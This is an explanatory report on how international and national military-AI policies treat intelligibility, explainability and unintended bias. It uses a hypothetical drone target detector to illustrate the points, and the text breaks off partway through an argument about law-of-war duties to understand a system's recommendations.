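# Intelligibility and Fairness in Military AI: What Operators Must Be Able to Understand

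## What intelligibility and fairness mean in military AI

Intelligibility and fairness are two principles that governments have set for artificial intelligence (AI), including the AI that armed forces use to search images, sort intelligence and suggest targets. A system is intelligible to the degree that the people concerned with it can understand how it works and why it gives its outputs. Fairness is harder to define, but in military use it mostly concerns whether mistakes affect some people more often than others for reasons nobody intended. Both principles are difficult to meet with a learned model, which engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule, because even the engineers often cannot explain a particular output.

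*AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, proposed five principles as the basis for a code covering every sector. The second is that AI "should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness", as worded in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*. The fifth is that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

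Most of the inquiry concerned civilian life, and it drew its vocabulary from there. Witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely, sometimes interchangeably, so the committee used "intelligibility" as the umbrella term for two approaches. Technical transparency is access to a system's code, data, design and documents. Explainability is a system's ability to give reasons for an output that a person can follow. Witnesses wanted a high degree of intelligibility in the courts, healthcare, some financial products and driverless cars. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, and Amnesty International added weapons systems. The committee concluded that full technical transparency was difficult, perhaps impossible, for some systems and would often help no one. It still thought transparency imperative in certain safety-critical settings, and wanted regulators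 there to be able to demand more transparent AI "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy".

Some witnesses disagreed. Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia pointed out that people already rely every day on systems too complex to understand as a whole, and that engineers can break them into pieces and test each one. A group of Edinburgh academics preferred to license critical systems on standardised tests, regardless of how they worked inside. The UK Government warned in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) that overemphasis on transparency could deter development, and that transparency could be prohibitively difficult for deep learning, the technique behind most current learned models. Neither the committee nor the government disputed this difficulty, but the committee would have delayed some uses of deep learning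 until good explanations existed, while the government would have weighed the lack of an explanation against the benefits.

### How a learned model produces a score

The rest of this report uses a hypothetical example. An air force flies drones over a rural district and collects far more images than its analysts can study. A learned model, called a detector, searches each image for possible military vehicles, draws a box around each candidate and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Software drops the low-scoring boxes, ranks the rest by score and passes the list to an analyst. The top box on today's list is in a farmyard and has a score of 0.94.

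A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A colour patch of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. The detector's first layer multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. It repeats this with many different sets of weights to produce a new list of numbers. The next layer does the same to that list, and so on through dozens of layers. The last step converts a single weighted sum, z, to a score between 0 and 1, commonly with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95.

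Engineers start with random weights, feed in images on which people have already marked the vehicles, and measure how far the scores are from the correct answers. An algorithm, rather than a person, then adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the scores on the training images are mostly right, and the engineers freeze the weights.

Suppose an engineer had written a rule instead: score = 0.5 × outline + 0.3 × track marks + 0.2 × engine heat, with a person rating each feature from 0 to 1. A patch with a clear outline and clear tracks but a cold engine scores 0.8, and anyone can see why. This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. The detector has millions of weights and no term for tracks. One weight, say 0.037, connects one unnamed sum to another, and its contribution depends on the image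 and on all the weights around it. A reader with every parameter on paper could redo the arithmetic, get 0.94 again, and still not know whether the score came from the shape of the vehicle or from the churned mud that surrounded most of the tanks in the training images.

The Lords committee heard that decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, are easier to understand than deep networks and usually need less data, but that deep networks can be more accurate given the right data. A regulator who required the simpler model might therefore get a detector that misses more tanks or mistakes more tractors for tanks.

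### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three reasons people can fail to understand a system: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes from the character and scale of machine learning. Burrell was writing about systems such as spam filters and credit scores, but the distinctions apply to the detector with little change.

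Military work is more secretive than almost any other. The manufacturer guards its design and the air force classifies its test results. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes internal transparency, which covers what a military's own operators can know about how a system functions, from external transparency towards allies and other outsiders. States are more willing to promise internal transparency. They have reason to withhold information, since openness could show an enemy how to corrupt the training data or interfere with the system. Secrecy can also limit what a military knows about the systems it uses. If an allied country supplied the detector, the analyst's own engineers may never have seen the training images.

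Lack of expertise is a separate problem that disclosure does not solve. An analyst may spot a disguised launcher at a glance and still not understand a forty-page test report. The statistician David Spiegelhalter warned the Lords committee that telling "everybody everything" could be actively unhelpful, and that users need information they can access, understand to some extent and criticise. Training and better documents both help.

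Neither clearance nor training removes the mismatch between the model's calculation and human reasoning. Even the engineer who built the detector, with full access and expertise, finds millions of weights that don't correspond to ideas a person would use. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, warns in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that when several AI systems feed one another, the combined output may be impossible to explain even if someone can explain each part. Technical transparency mainly addresses secrecy, while explainability is an attempt to work around the mismatch. The value of explainability depends on faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what drove the model's output.

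### Who needs to understand the detector

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. The paper sorts people into roles, and one of its worked scenarios is an order to kill or capture a target whom a machine-learning system helped to find. Military analysts operate the system, a mission commander makes the decision, employees of militaries and contractors created the system, and members of a tribunal may examine it afterwards. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that role lists like this are too coarse and conflate what people know with what they need. For example, an auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer without having the developer's training. In a small unit, one officer may also fill two of the roles. For these reasons, it is safer to start from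 what each person has to decide than from their role.

The analyst is the operator, the person who uses the system's outputs or directs it. To decide whether to believe the farmyard box, the analyst needs to know what in the image raised the score and which harmless objects tend to raise it too. The score can also mislead, because 0.94 means a 94 per cent chance only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In that case, about 94 in every 100 boxes with that score contain military vehicles.

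A commander has little use for a model's weights. Tomsett and colleagues thought that a system's inner workings would rarely matter much to a decision-maker who does not operate it, though Marijan treats it as an open question how deep a commander's understanding must go. A commander does need a sense of how often the detector's list is wrong, and one who hears only the false positive rate, the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged, may trust the list far too much. Suppose the day's images contain 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. The base rate, the share of cases that really are what the system is looking for, is 1 per cent. The detector flags 90 of the 100 military vehicles. It also flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, which makes 198 false alarms. Of the 288 vehicles on the list, 90 are military, so its precision is about 31 per cent even though the false positive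 rate is only 2 per cent.

The legal adviser applies three rules of the law of war. Distinction governs whom and what an attack may target, proportionality limits the harm it may cause to civilians, and the rule of precautions sets out the checks that must come first. In the farmyard case, the adviser needs to know whether anyone has tested the detector on similar terrain and vehicles, and what other checks the analyst had time to make.

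Engineers want to know why the detector fails so that they can correct it. They need the weights, the training data and reports from the field about which boxes were wrong. An investigator, who may arrive months later, depends on traceability, the ability to reconstruct how people built and used a system and how it produced an output. That means knowing which version was running, what the cut-off score was and what the analyst's screen showed.

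The person identified as a target also has a stake in the system's output but will probably learn nothing about it. Tomsett and colleagues list "the target, or agent identified as the target", which includes a farmer whose tractor is wrongly marked as a target. A loan applicant can ask why the bank refused and contest the answer, but an armed force will not explain its detector to people in the district, because enemy crews could use the explanation to hide. The farmer therefore depends on someone in the decision chain understanding the system well enough to catch the mistake.

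### Understanding and prediction

Knowing how a system generally behaves is different from understanding one output. An analyst may know that false alarms rise when the sun is low and still have no idea why the system gave this box a score of 0.94 at noon. The Lords committee noted that source code is not enough to explain a particular output, because it leaves out the data the system received on that occasion and how the system processed them. Chris Reed, a law professor, told the committee that people can sometimes explain a system's decision process before anyone uses it, but sometimes can discover it only afterwards, by testing the system in the same circumstances. Reed thought an explanation found afterwards could be enough where the benefits to society were large and money could compensate for any loss, but not where fundamental rights were at risk. A strike on a farmyard plainly puts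 fundamental rights at risk, so an explanation found afterwards would not meet Reed's test.

Predictability is how well a person can foresee what a system will do in given conditions. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes it from understandability, holding that an AI system should do what people expect and do so for intelligible reasons. Either can exist without the other. After a year of use, an analyst may predict very well which barns the detector will flag without being able to say why, while an engineer who knows exactly how the layers work may be unable to predict how the detector will perform in snow.

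The Edinburgh proposal to license systems on test results rests on something like the view that users only need to predict what a system will do. Boothby worries that a system can pass its tests by reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and later go disastrously wrong by the same logic. If the detector's scores depended on mud, it would do well in every test held in a wet spring and then fail in a dry August. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists misclassifying targets in unfamiliar conditions among the hazards of learned systems. Test results therefore support a prediction only as far as the tests resemble the field. Some of the Lords' witnesses thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts, who also make mistakes. Boothby replies that people can usually identify and learn from a human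 error, but may not find out what went wrong in an AI process in time, or at all.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and automation bias

The detector belongs to a decision support system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes these systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. If the same detector is connected to a munition that dives on the highest-scoring box, the result is an autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human action once activated. Diplomats have spent years discussing autonomous weapons. In November 2026, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed to keep talking but left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

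Decision-support software shapes a decision before a person reaches it, though it can look like the safe alternative because the person still decides. The ICRC holds that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law, and that well-designed decision support may help to spare civilians. But the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) also points out that learned systems can select and prioritise data without human intervention. An analyst with 288 boxes and a few hours will start at the top of the list, and nobody may look at the vehicles below the cut-off.

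The analyst may also come to approve boxes by habit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) raises the same concern about targeting, where people may still formally make the decision without thinking critically enough about it. Rejecting every box would discard the 90 that are correct. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. This requires a way to tell them apart, which intelligibility is supposed to provide.

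### Where fairness comes in

Any detector must favour some things over others. Ansgar Koene, who gave evidence to the Lords committee, distinguished bias that is part of the task from bias that is not, and said the second kind is often unintended and unknown "unless explicitly looked for". Scoring a tank above a tree is part of the task. But suppose most of the training images came from exercises in another country, where the only trucks with canvas covers were military ones. In the drone's district, the hill villages use such trucks to carry fodder and the valley towns do not, so the detector will raise more false alarms in the hill villages. This systematic error is unintended bias, and formal measures of fairness count it in various ways.

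The committee's main remedies were more representative data and more diverse teams of developers. "Representative" has a fairly clear meaning for civilian systems, because developers can sample the population. An air force would need images of the vehicles, farms and seasons in the next place it fights, and it may not know where that will be.

UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists biased data and the "black box" nature of AI among the same technological risks, and the two are hard to separate in practice. When people cannot see how a system errs, it is harder for them to see whom its errors affect. The briefing *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) reports a similar warning from experts that when a system's decisions are unclear, it can be hard to tell whether it is behaving fairly. An opaque detector can still be checked by counting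 its false alarms in each village, which requires no view inside the model. But somebody has to think of dividing the count by village, and has to know which detections were false alarms. If the air force strikes a fodder truck and nobody visits the site, its records may show one more military vehicle destroyed.

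## What official texts require operators to understand

Nearly every official text on military AI requires somebody to understand the system, but the texts differ on who that is, what they must understand, how well, and what follows if they don't. Under some wordings, the analyst looking at the farmyard box would be entitled to a reason for the score of 0.94. Under others, the analyst would be entitled only to training on the detector, and one early draft required only that technical experts understand the detector.

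### US rules from 2012 to 2023

The earliest of these rules is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09. It required weapons with autonomous functions to have an interface that was "readily understandable to trained operators", gave "traceable feedback on system status" and offered clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before the military fielded a weapon that needed senior approval, officials also had to make sure that operators and commanders had the training and doctrine to understand its "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" in realistic conditions.

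A screen that shows whether a weapon is searching, tracking or about to fire would do much to meet these requirements. None of them concerns why the weapon picked one object over another. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the conditions for senior approval, except the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, proposed general rules for AI in its *AI Principles*. After a year of public listening sessions, expert consultations and practical exercises, it recommended that the Department's AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "traceable", the Board wanted AI engineering to be advanced enough that "technical experts possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its methods of operation. An air force could have met that standard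 even if the analyst using an AI detector knew nothing about it, as long as the engineers did.

The Department of Defense adopted the five principles in February 2020 but changed the wording. In *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), "relevant personnel" must have an appropriate understanding. That could include the analyst, the commander and the investigator, and since the Department replaced a narrower term, it probably meant to include at least some of them. But the Department also decides who is relevant. These people must still understand the technology, how engineers developed it and how the force operates it, with auditable methods, data sources and documents. This is mostly technical transparency, which would help an engineer or auditor more than an analyst with 288 boxes to check.

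Two smaller edits also matter. The Board had wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, and the adopted version leaves that word out. The Board had also wanted the Department to avoid unintended bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons", while the Department promised to "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The adopted wording is broader, because it covers bias that harms nobody, but it is also easier to meet, because a force can reduce a bias and still have plenty left. (Neither version uses the word "fair", which the Board avoided because armed forces do not seek a fair fight.)

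The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) revised the 2012 directive and wrote the five principles into it. It also added a requirement that the technology and data behind a weapon be transparent, open to audit and "explainable by relevant personnel". Because the wording is "by" relevant personnel rather than "to" operators, it requires only that certain people be able to explain the technology and data, not that operators be given a reason. An engineer who can brief a review board on the training images might be enough.

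The new directive kept the requirement that trained operators be able to readily understand the interface, and added that the interface might, for example, clearly indicate what operators need to do and what the system will do. It also changed "traceable" feedback on system status to "transparent" feedback. These clauses help a crew know whether they or the machine should act next, which is valuable in a fast engagement, but they would not help anyone judge whether the machine has picked the right vehicle.

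Other parts of the 2023 text suit learned models better. A weapon needs a fresh senior review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what officials approved, so a major retraining could trigger one. The Department also ordered its research office and its Chief Digital and AI Office to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles. The order was sensible, and it shows that the Department did not think anyone could test a system against the principles as they stood.

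The directive probably does not cover the detector in the drone example. It excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system, and the detector runs on an analyst's computer, away from any weapon. The 2020 principles do cover it, since they apply in and out of combat, but they include no approval procedure. The analyst's software is therefore subject to weaker rules than a munition would be, even though its list may determine what the munition hits.

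### NATO, Britain and the voluntary declarations

NATO adopted six principles in its 2021 AI strategy. The principle on explainability and traceability commits allies to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", through review methods, sources and procedures, with checks by NATO or member states. It does not specify who must understand the applications. A separate principle on bias promises proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in development, use and data sets. When allies revised the strategy in 2024, they kept the six principles and paid more attention to generative AI and shared testing.

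The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, went further. Under its principle of understanding, relevant individuals must appropriately understand both a system and its outputs, and designers must build in the means for them to do so. The ministry says the level of understanding needed will vary with the role. One person may need to know a system's purpose and when it should not be used, while another may need to know how well it performs and how it fails.

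The ministry also admits that some learned systems are hard to explain fully. It requires that people be able to audit either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies those who are formally responsible. Because either is enough, the air force could audit only the detector's outputs, by counting its errors against known vehicles, without learning anything about why the farmyard scored 0.94. The ministry's position resembles the one the UK government took in its 2018 reply to the Lords committee.

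The British text is stricter than the American one about who must act on bias. It requires the people responsible for a system to proactively mitigate unexpected or unintended biases and harms, both when they first introduce it and as it learns, changes or moves to a new use. If the air force tested a detector on one country's exercises and then used it over the hill villages, that duty would apply again. The ministry's later staff guidance turns these principles into procedures.

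The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though endorsement creates no legal duty. The declaration distinguishes two groups that the phrase "relevant personnel" tends to merge. People who use a system, or approve its use, should be trained to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of it, so that they can make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Methods, data sources, design procedures and documents should be transparent to defence personnel who can audit them. States should also take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias. These provisions match what different people need to know fairly well, but they give the analyst only a general account of the detector, with no information about the box it ranks highest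 today.

The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain have produced similar voluntary texts. The blueprint from the 2024 summit in Seoul is unusual because it directly addresses outputs, which relevant personnel should be able to adequately "understand, explain, trace and trust". Appropriate reliance would be a better goal than trust, since an analyst who trusted all 288 boxes would be wrong about 198 of them. China did not endorse the blueprint. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not.

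The UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI affirmed that international law applies throughout a system's life cycle and invited states to give their views. It set no standard for what an operator should understand.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed more exact wording, but only for autonomous weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair then circulated successive drafts, which diplomats call the rolling text.

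An earlier draft directed states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". This is stronger than the American wording in one respect, because the effects must be explainable to the people responsible for using the weapons. The chair's later draft dropped the clause, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for it to be restored.

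The remaining text was closer to the Political Declaration. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) has states ensure an understanding of the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects through testing, including realistic simulations, and through training for operators and those in the responsible chain of command. Another clause covers measures taken "as much as possible" against unintended bias, including bias in data sets.

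Some delegations kept pressing for the dropped words in 2026. In a UN transcript of the talks, one delegate acknowledged this and said the difficulty was that the terms have separate technical meanings. In the delegate's view, a weapon had to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its effects within the law, so both words needed a qualifier such as "adequately". This is a reasonable reading of what explanations are for, but it means the clause could have worked only if someone later decided what was adequate for each weapon.

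The experts finished in September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but American and Russian diplomats had cut it heavily on the last day. They removed requirements that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, ethical considerations in their use, and human review, before a strike, of the targets that AI identifies, according to Tan's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). The changes were made in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

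Xinhua and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) both took this account from the *Washington Post*, so they do not corroborate each other. The newspaper relied on three people with knowledge of the talks and documents it had seen. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also says the final report fell short of the progress states had made, but still considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

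At the review conference in November, a majority of states initially backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but treaty negotiations did not follow. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument" that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and states will decide only then whether it should be binding.

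Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports Russia's position that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The convention works by consensus, so the majority could not overrule the two objectors.

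China's stated position stresses control more than understanding. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons are lethal, run without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, so long as people keep control, can suspend them at any time, and use them reliably and within the law. Few real weapons are impossible to stop, so a ban on these terms might cover almost no weapons. China called for more explainable and predictable AI in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, but it addressed that call to developers of AI in general.

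The main texts compare as follows.

| Text | Who must understand | What | How well | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2012 directive | Trained operators, commanders | Interface, capabilities, limitations | "Readily" (interface) | Binding inside the Department, with waivers |
| Department of Defense, 2020 principles | "Relevant personnel" | Technology, development, methods of operation | "Appropriate" | Department policy |
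| Department of Defense, 2023 directive | Trained operators; "relevant personnel" | Interface; technologies and data sources | "Readily"; able to explain | Binding inside the Department |
| NATO, 2021 | Nobody named | AI applications | "Appropriately" | Political commitment |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Relevant individuals | Systems and their outputs | "Appropriately" | Ministry policy |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Users and those who approve use | Capabilities and limitations | "Sufficiently" | Voluntary |
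| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Relevant personnel | Outputs | "Adequately" | Voluntary |
| CCW GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Operators and chain of command, through training | Capabilities, limitations, anticipated effects | No level given | Draft |

### The January 2026 US strategy

The United States changed its emphasis in 2026. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy as a six-page memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. In it, Hegseth orders an "AI-first" force and sets up seven projects, including one on AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The word "interpretable" appears once, in a line about a project on deterrence, and no passage sets out what an operator should understand.

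Hegseth's main reason is competition. He argues in the memorandum that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Department wants to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. That leaves little time to learn how a new model fails before the next one replaces it.

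To speed things up, the strategy creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can "waive non-statutory requirements". It also wants "blockers" removed from policies, including those on testing, evaluation and certification. The board cannot waive an act of Congress, but Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles are Department policy, so on a plain reading it could waive their clauses on explainability and interfaces for a particular project. Whether it has done so is not publicly known.

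The memorandum's section "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" rejects diversity, equity and inclusion, along with "social ideology", and bars models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". It gives the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to establish benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must include standard language permitting "any lawful use", so that a supplier's usage policy cannot rule out a lawful military application. The office must also bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

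Hegseth was blunter in a speech on 12 January. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him announcing the end of "equitable AI" and other "social justice infusions that constrain and confuse our employment of this technology". He said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities", which the Department would use securely and within the law.

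An intelligence officer who asks a language model an uncomfortable question needs a true answer, and a model that avoids true answers for political reasons is a bad intelligence tool. It is also fair to ask why a software company's terms of use should decide which lawful operations an elected government can carry out.

Critics doubted that the new standard would work. A commentator in R Street's *Tech leader* agreed that military AI needs factually accurate outputs, but asked what objectivity could mean when a system assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to prioritize. In the drone example, whether the farmyard box contains a military vehicle is a fact that someone could check. But which of the 288 boxes deserves attention first depends on what the commander is trying to do, and no benchmark of truthfulness can settle that.

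Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) objected that the strategy omits any mention of ethical use. It also pointed out that "any lawful use" holds AI only to the law that governs all force, with no higher standard for autonomy. The strategy does not rescind the earlier policy on human control either, so commanders might interpret the combination differently or ignore the older part. (The article calls that policy "meaningful human control", although the directive's actual phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment".)

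The attack on "equitable AI" creates further confusion because "Equitable" is the name of the 2020 principle on unintended bias. If a detector raises more false alarms in hill villages because of the trucks in its training images, that is an error rather than ideological tuning, and a force that wants accurate targeting has every reason to fix it. The memorandum itself supports a narrow reading, since it concerns ideological tuning and answers to prompts. But an official who had only heard the speech could easily conclude that the secretary had just abolished village-by-village error checks.

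The 90-day deadline for the objectivity benchmarks passed on 9 April 2026, and their status is not publicly clear. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in March the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software for testing suppliers' models against defined benchmarks. This software could run objectivity tests, but the report does not link it to the objectivity benchmarks. Separately, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, part of the annual defence act, requires a team under the Chief Digital and AI Office to develop a standard framework for assessing the Department's models. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this requirement because it is statutory.

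### The June 2026 memorandum and the older rules

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires that AI across the national security agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions, and a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including outside the conditions its designers intended. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it as needed.

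None of the four requires a person to know why a system gave an output. The detector could count as reliable and robust if it found 90 of every 100 military vehicles in mud, dust and snow, even if its engineers had no idea how it did so. This is close to the view of the Edinburgh academics who told the Lords committee to license systems on test results. The definition of robustness meets part of the objection to that view, since it covers conditions outside the intended ones. Controllability, however, depends on learning the outcomes, and an air force that never visits the fodder truck will not know there is anything to correct.

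The memorandum still addresses understanding, but through training. It gave officials 120 days to create a curriculum so that relevant personnel could use AI in line with guidance and keep up with its "capabilities, limitations, and implications for national security". This requirement concerns AI in general, whereas the 2012 directive required operators to understand the limitations of the particular weapon they were operating. The memorandum also forbids agencies to "embed ideological bias" in AI but does not mention unintended bias.

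It also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security, "and associated guidance". That presumably includes the accompanying framework, which required agencies to train operators of high-impact systems and to guard against harmful bias and overreliance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that the document only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The administration would answer that the document keeps commanders accountable and orders standard methods for testing, and both provisions are in the text.

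The memorandum gave the Department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, with yearly reviews afterwards. Tan reports that the government had published no new version by late September, so the public text was then still the 2023 version.

The status of the 2020 principles is similarly uncertain. Neither of the 2026 documents names or repeals them, and the 2023 directive repeats all five in full, so on paper they still applied to weapons when the September deadline passed. Their position is weaker outside weapons, because the January strategy ordered officials to bring existing guidance into line with it. The Department's web page about their adoption is now labeled as part of a historical collection, though this may only reflect its age. A new directive could end the uncertainty by repeating the principles or dropping them.

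### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

Most of these texts describe the required level of understanding only as appropriate, adequate or sufficient. The United States has defended this choice for years. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that no single level of human judgement suits every context, because weapons, types of warfare and even the functions within one weapon differ. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, American delegates repeated the argument in the recent sessions, calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and resisting fixed thresholds that could constrain operations.

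They have a point. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a rule that someone must first study the reasons for each detection would get them killed. The analyst with the farmyard box has a few hours. A fixed requirement strict enough to be useful to the analyst would be impossible for the crew to meet. The states on the other side of the argument also use the word, in the phrase they want to make binding, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

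But the argument only justifies varying the level from system to system, not leaving it unstated for each one. If nobody writes down what the analyst must know about this detector before acting on its list, whatever the analyst happens to know can pass as appropriate, and an investigator has no standard for judging the analyst's conduct after a bad strike. The 2023 directive partly addresses this for weapons, because named officials must approve certain systems and can refuse. The British policy also helps, because the audit must satisfy the people formally responsible. For decision support software in the United States, the 2020 principles leave the level open and name no one to set it.

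A policy clause proves that a government made a commitment, which is especially useful to know if the government later deletes the clause, but it does not prove that anyone kept the commitment. The 2012 directive required the services to certify that operators had been through training, but it does not show how many had, how good the training was, or how often officials used the waiver. Certificates, approvals and waivers would provide that information, but armed forces publish few of them. Outsiders also cannot count on a court to order their release under the newest American text, the June memorandum, because it ends with a standard clause that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

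## Whether the law of war requires an explanation

No rule in the law of war expressly requires a commander to be able to explain a computer's output. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules require it indirectly. The rules require people to make judgements about targets and civilians, and someone who doesn't know where a recommendation came from may be unable to make those judgements.

The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Its central rules are also customary law, so they bind states that never ratified the treaty, such as the United States.

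### What each rule requires a commander to know

Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, at all times. Under Article 50, a force that doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Before striking the farmyard, a commander therefore needs good evidence that the box contains a military vehicle. Being on the detector's list is weak evidence, because only 90 of the 288 boxes on it contain a military vehicle. The farmyard box is at the top of the list, so its odds are better than that, but how much better depends on whether the scores are well calibrated in this district.

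Article 57 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. To judge proportionality, the commander has to predict who will be in the farmhouse and what the munition would do to its walls, and estimate how much one vehicle matters to today's operation. The detector doesn't provide these estimates, though other software might.

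The rule of precautions, also in Article 57, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to take "constant care" to spare civilians. What is feasible depends largely on time. An analyst with a few hours can request another drone pass and look for children in the yard.

All of this concerns what a commander could reasonably expect, so the outcome alone does not decide whether an attack was lawful. Kwik and van Engers (2021) explain in *Algorithmic fog of war* that the law does not penalise people who acted rationally and in good faith but were unlucky or made a reasonable mistake. But it requires them to consider the available intelligence, their weapons' characteristics and anything in the surroundings that could make those weapons less reliable. A commander who never asked how often the detector is wrong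 would struggle to defend a resulting mistake as reasonable.

### The case for knowing the grounds

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that all three rules depend on explanations. The argument has roughly this form:

1. The law requires a person to judge whether a target is lawful and whether an attack is proportionate.
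2. To judge a system's recommendation, a person must know what information produced it and how the system weighed that information.
3. Today's neural networks do not give their users this knowledge.
4. A commander who relies on such a network therefore cannot make the judgement that the law requires.

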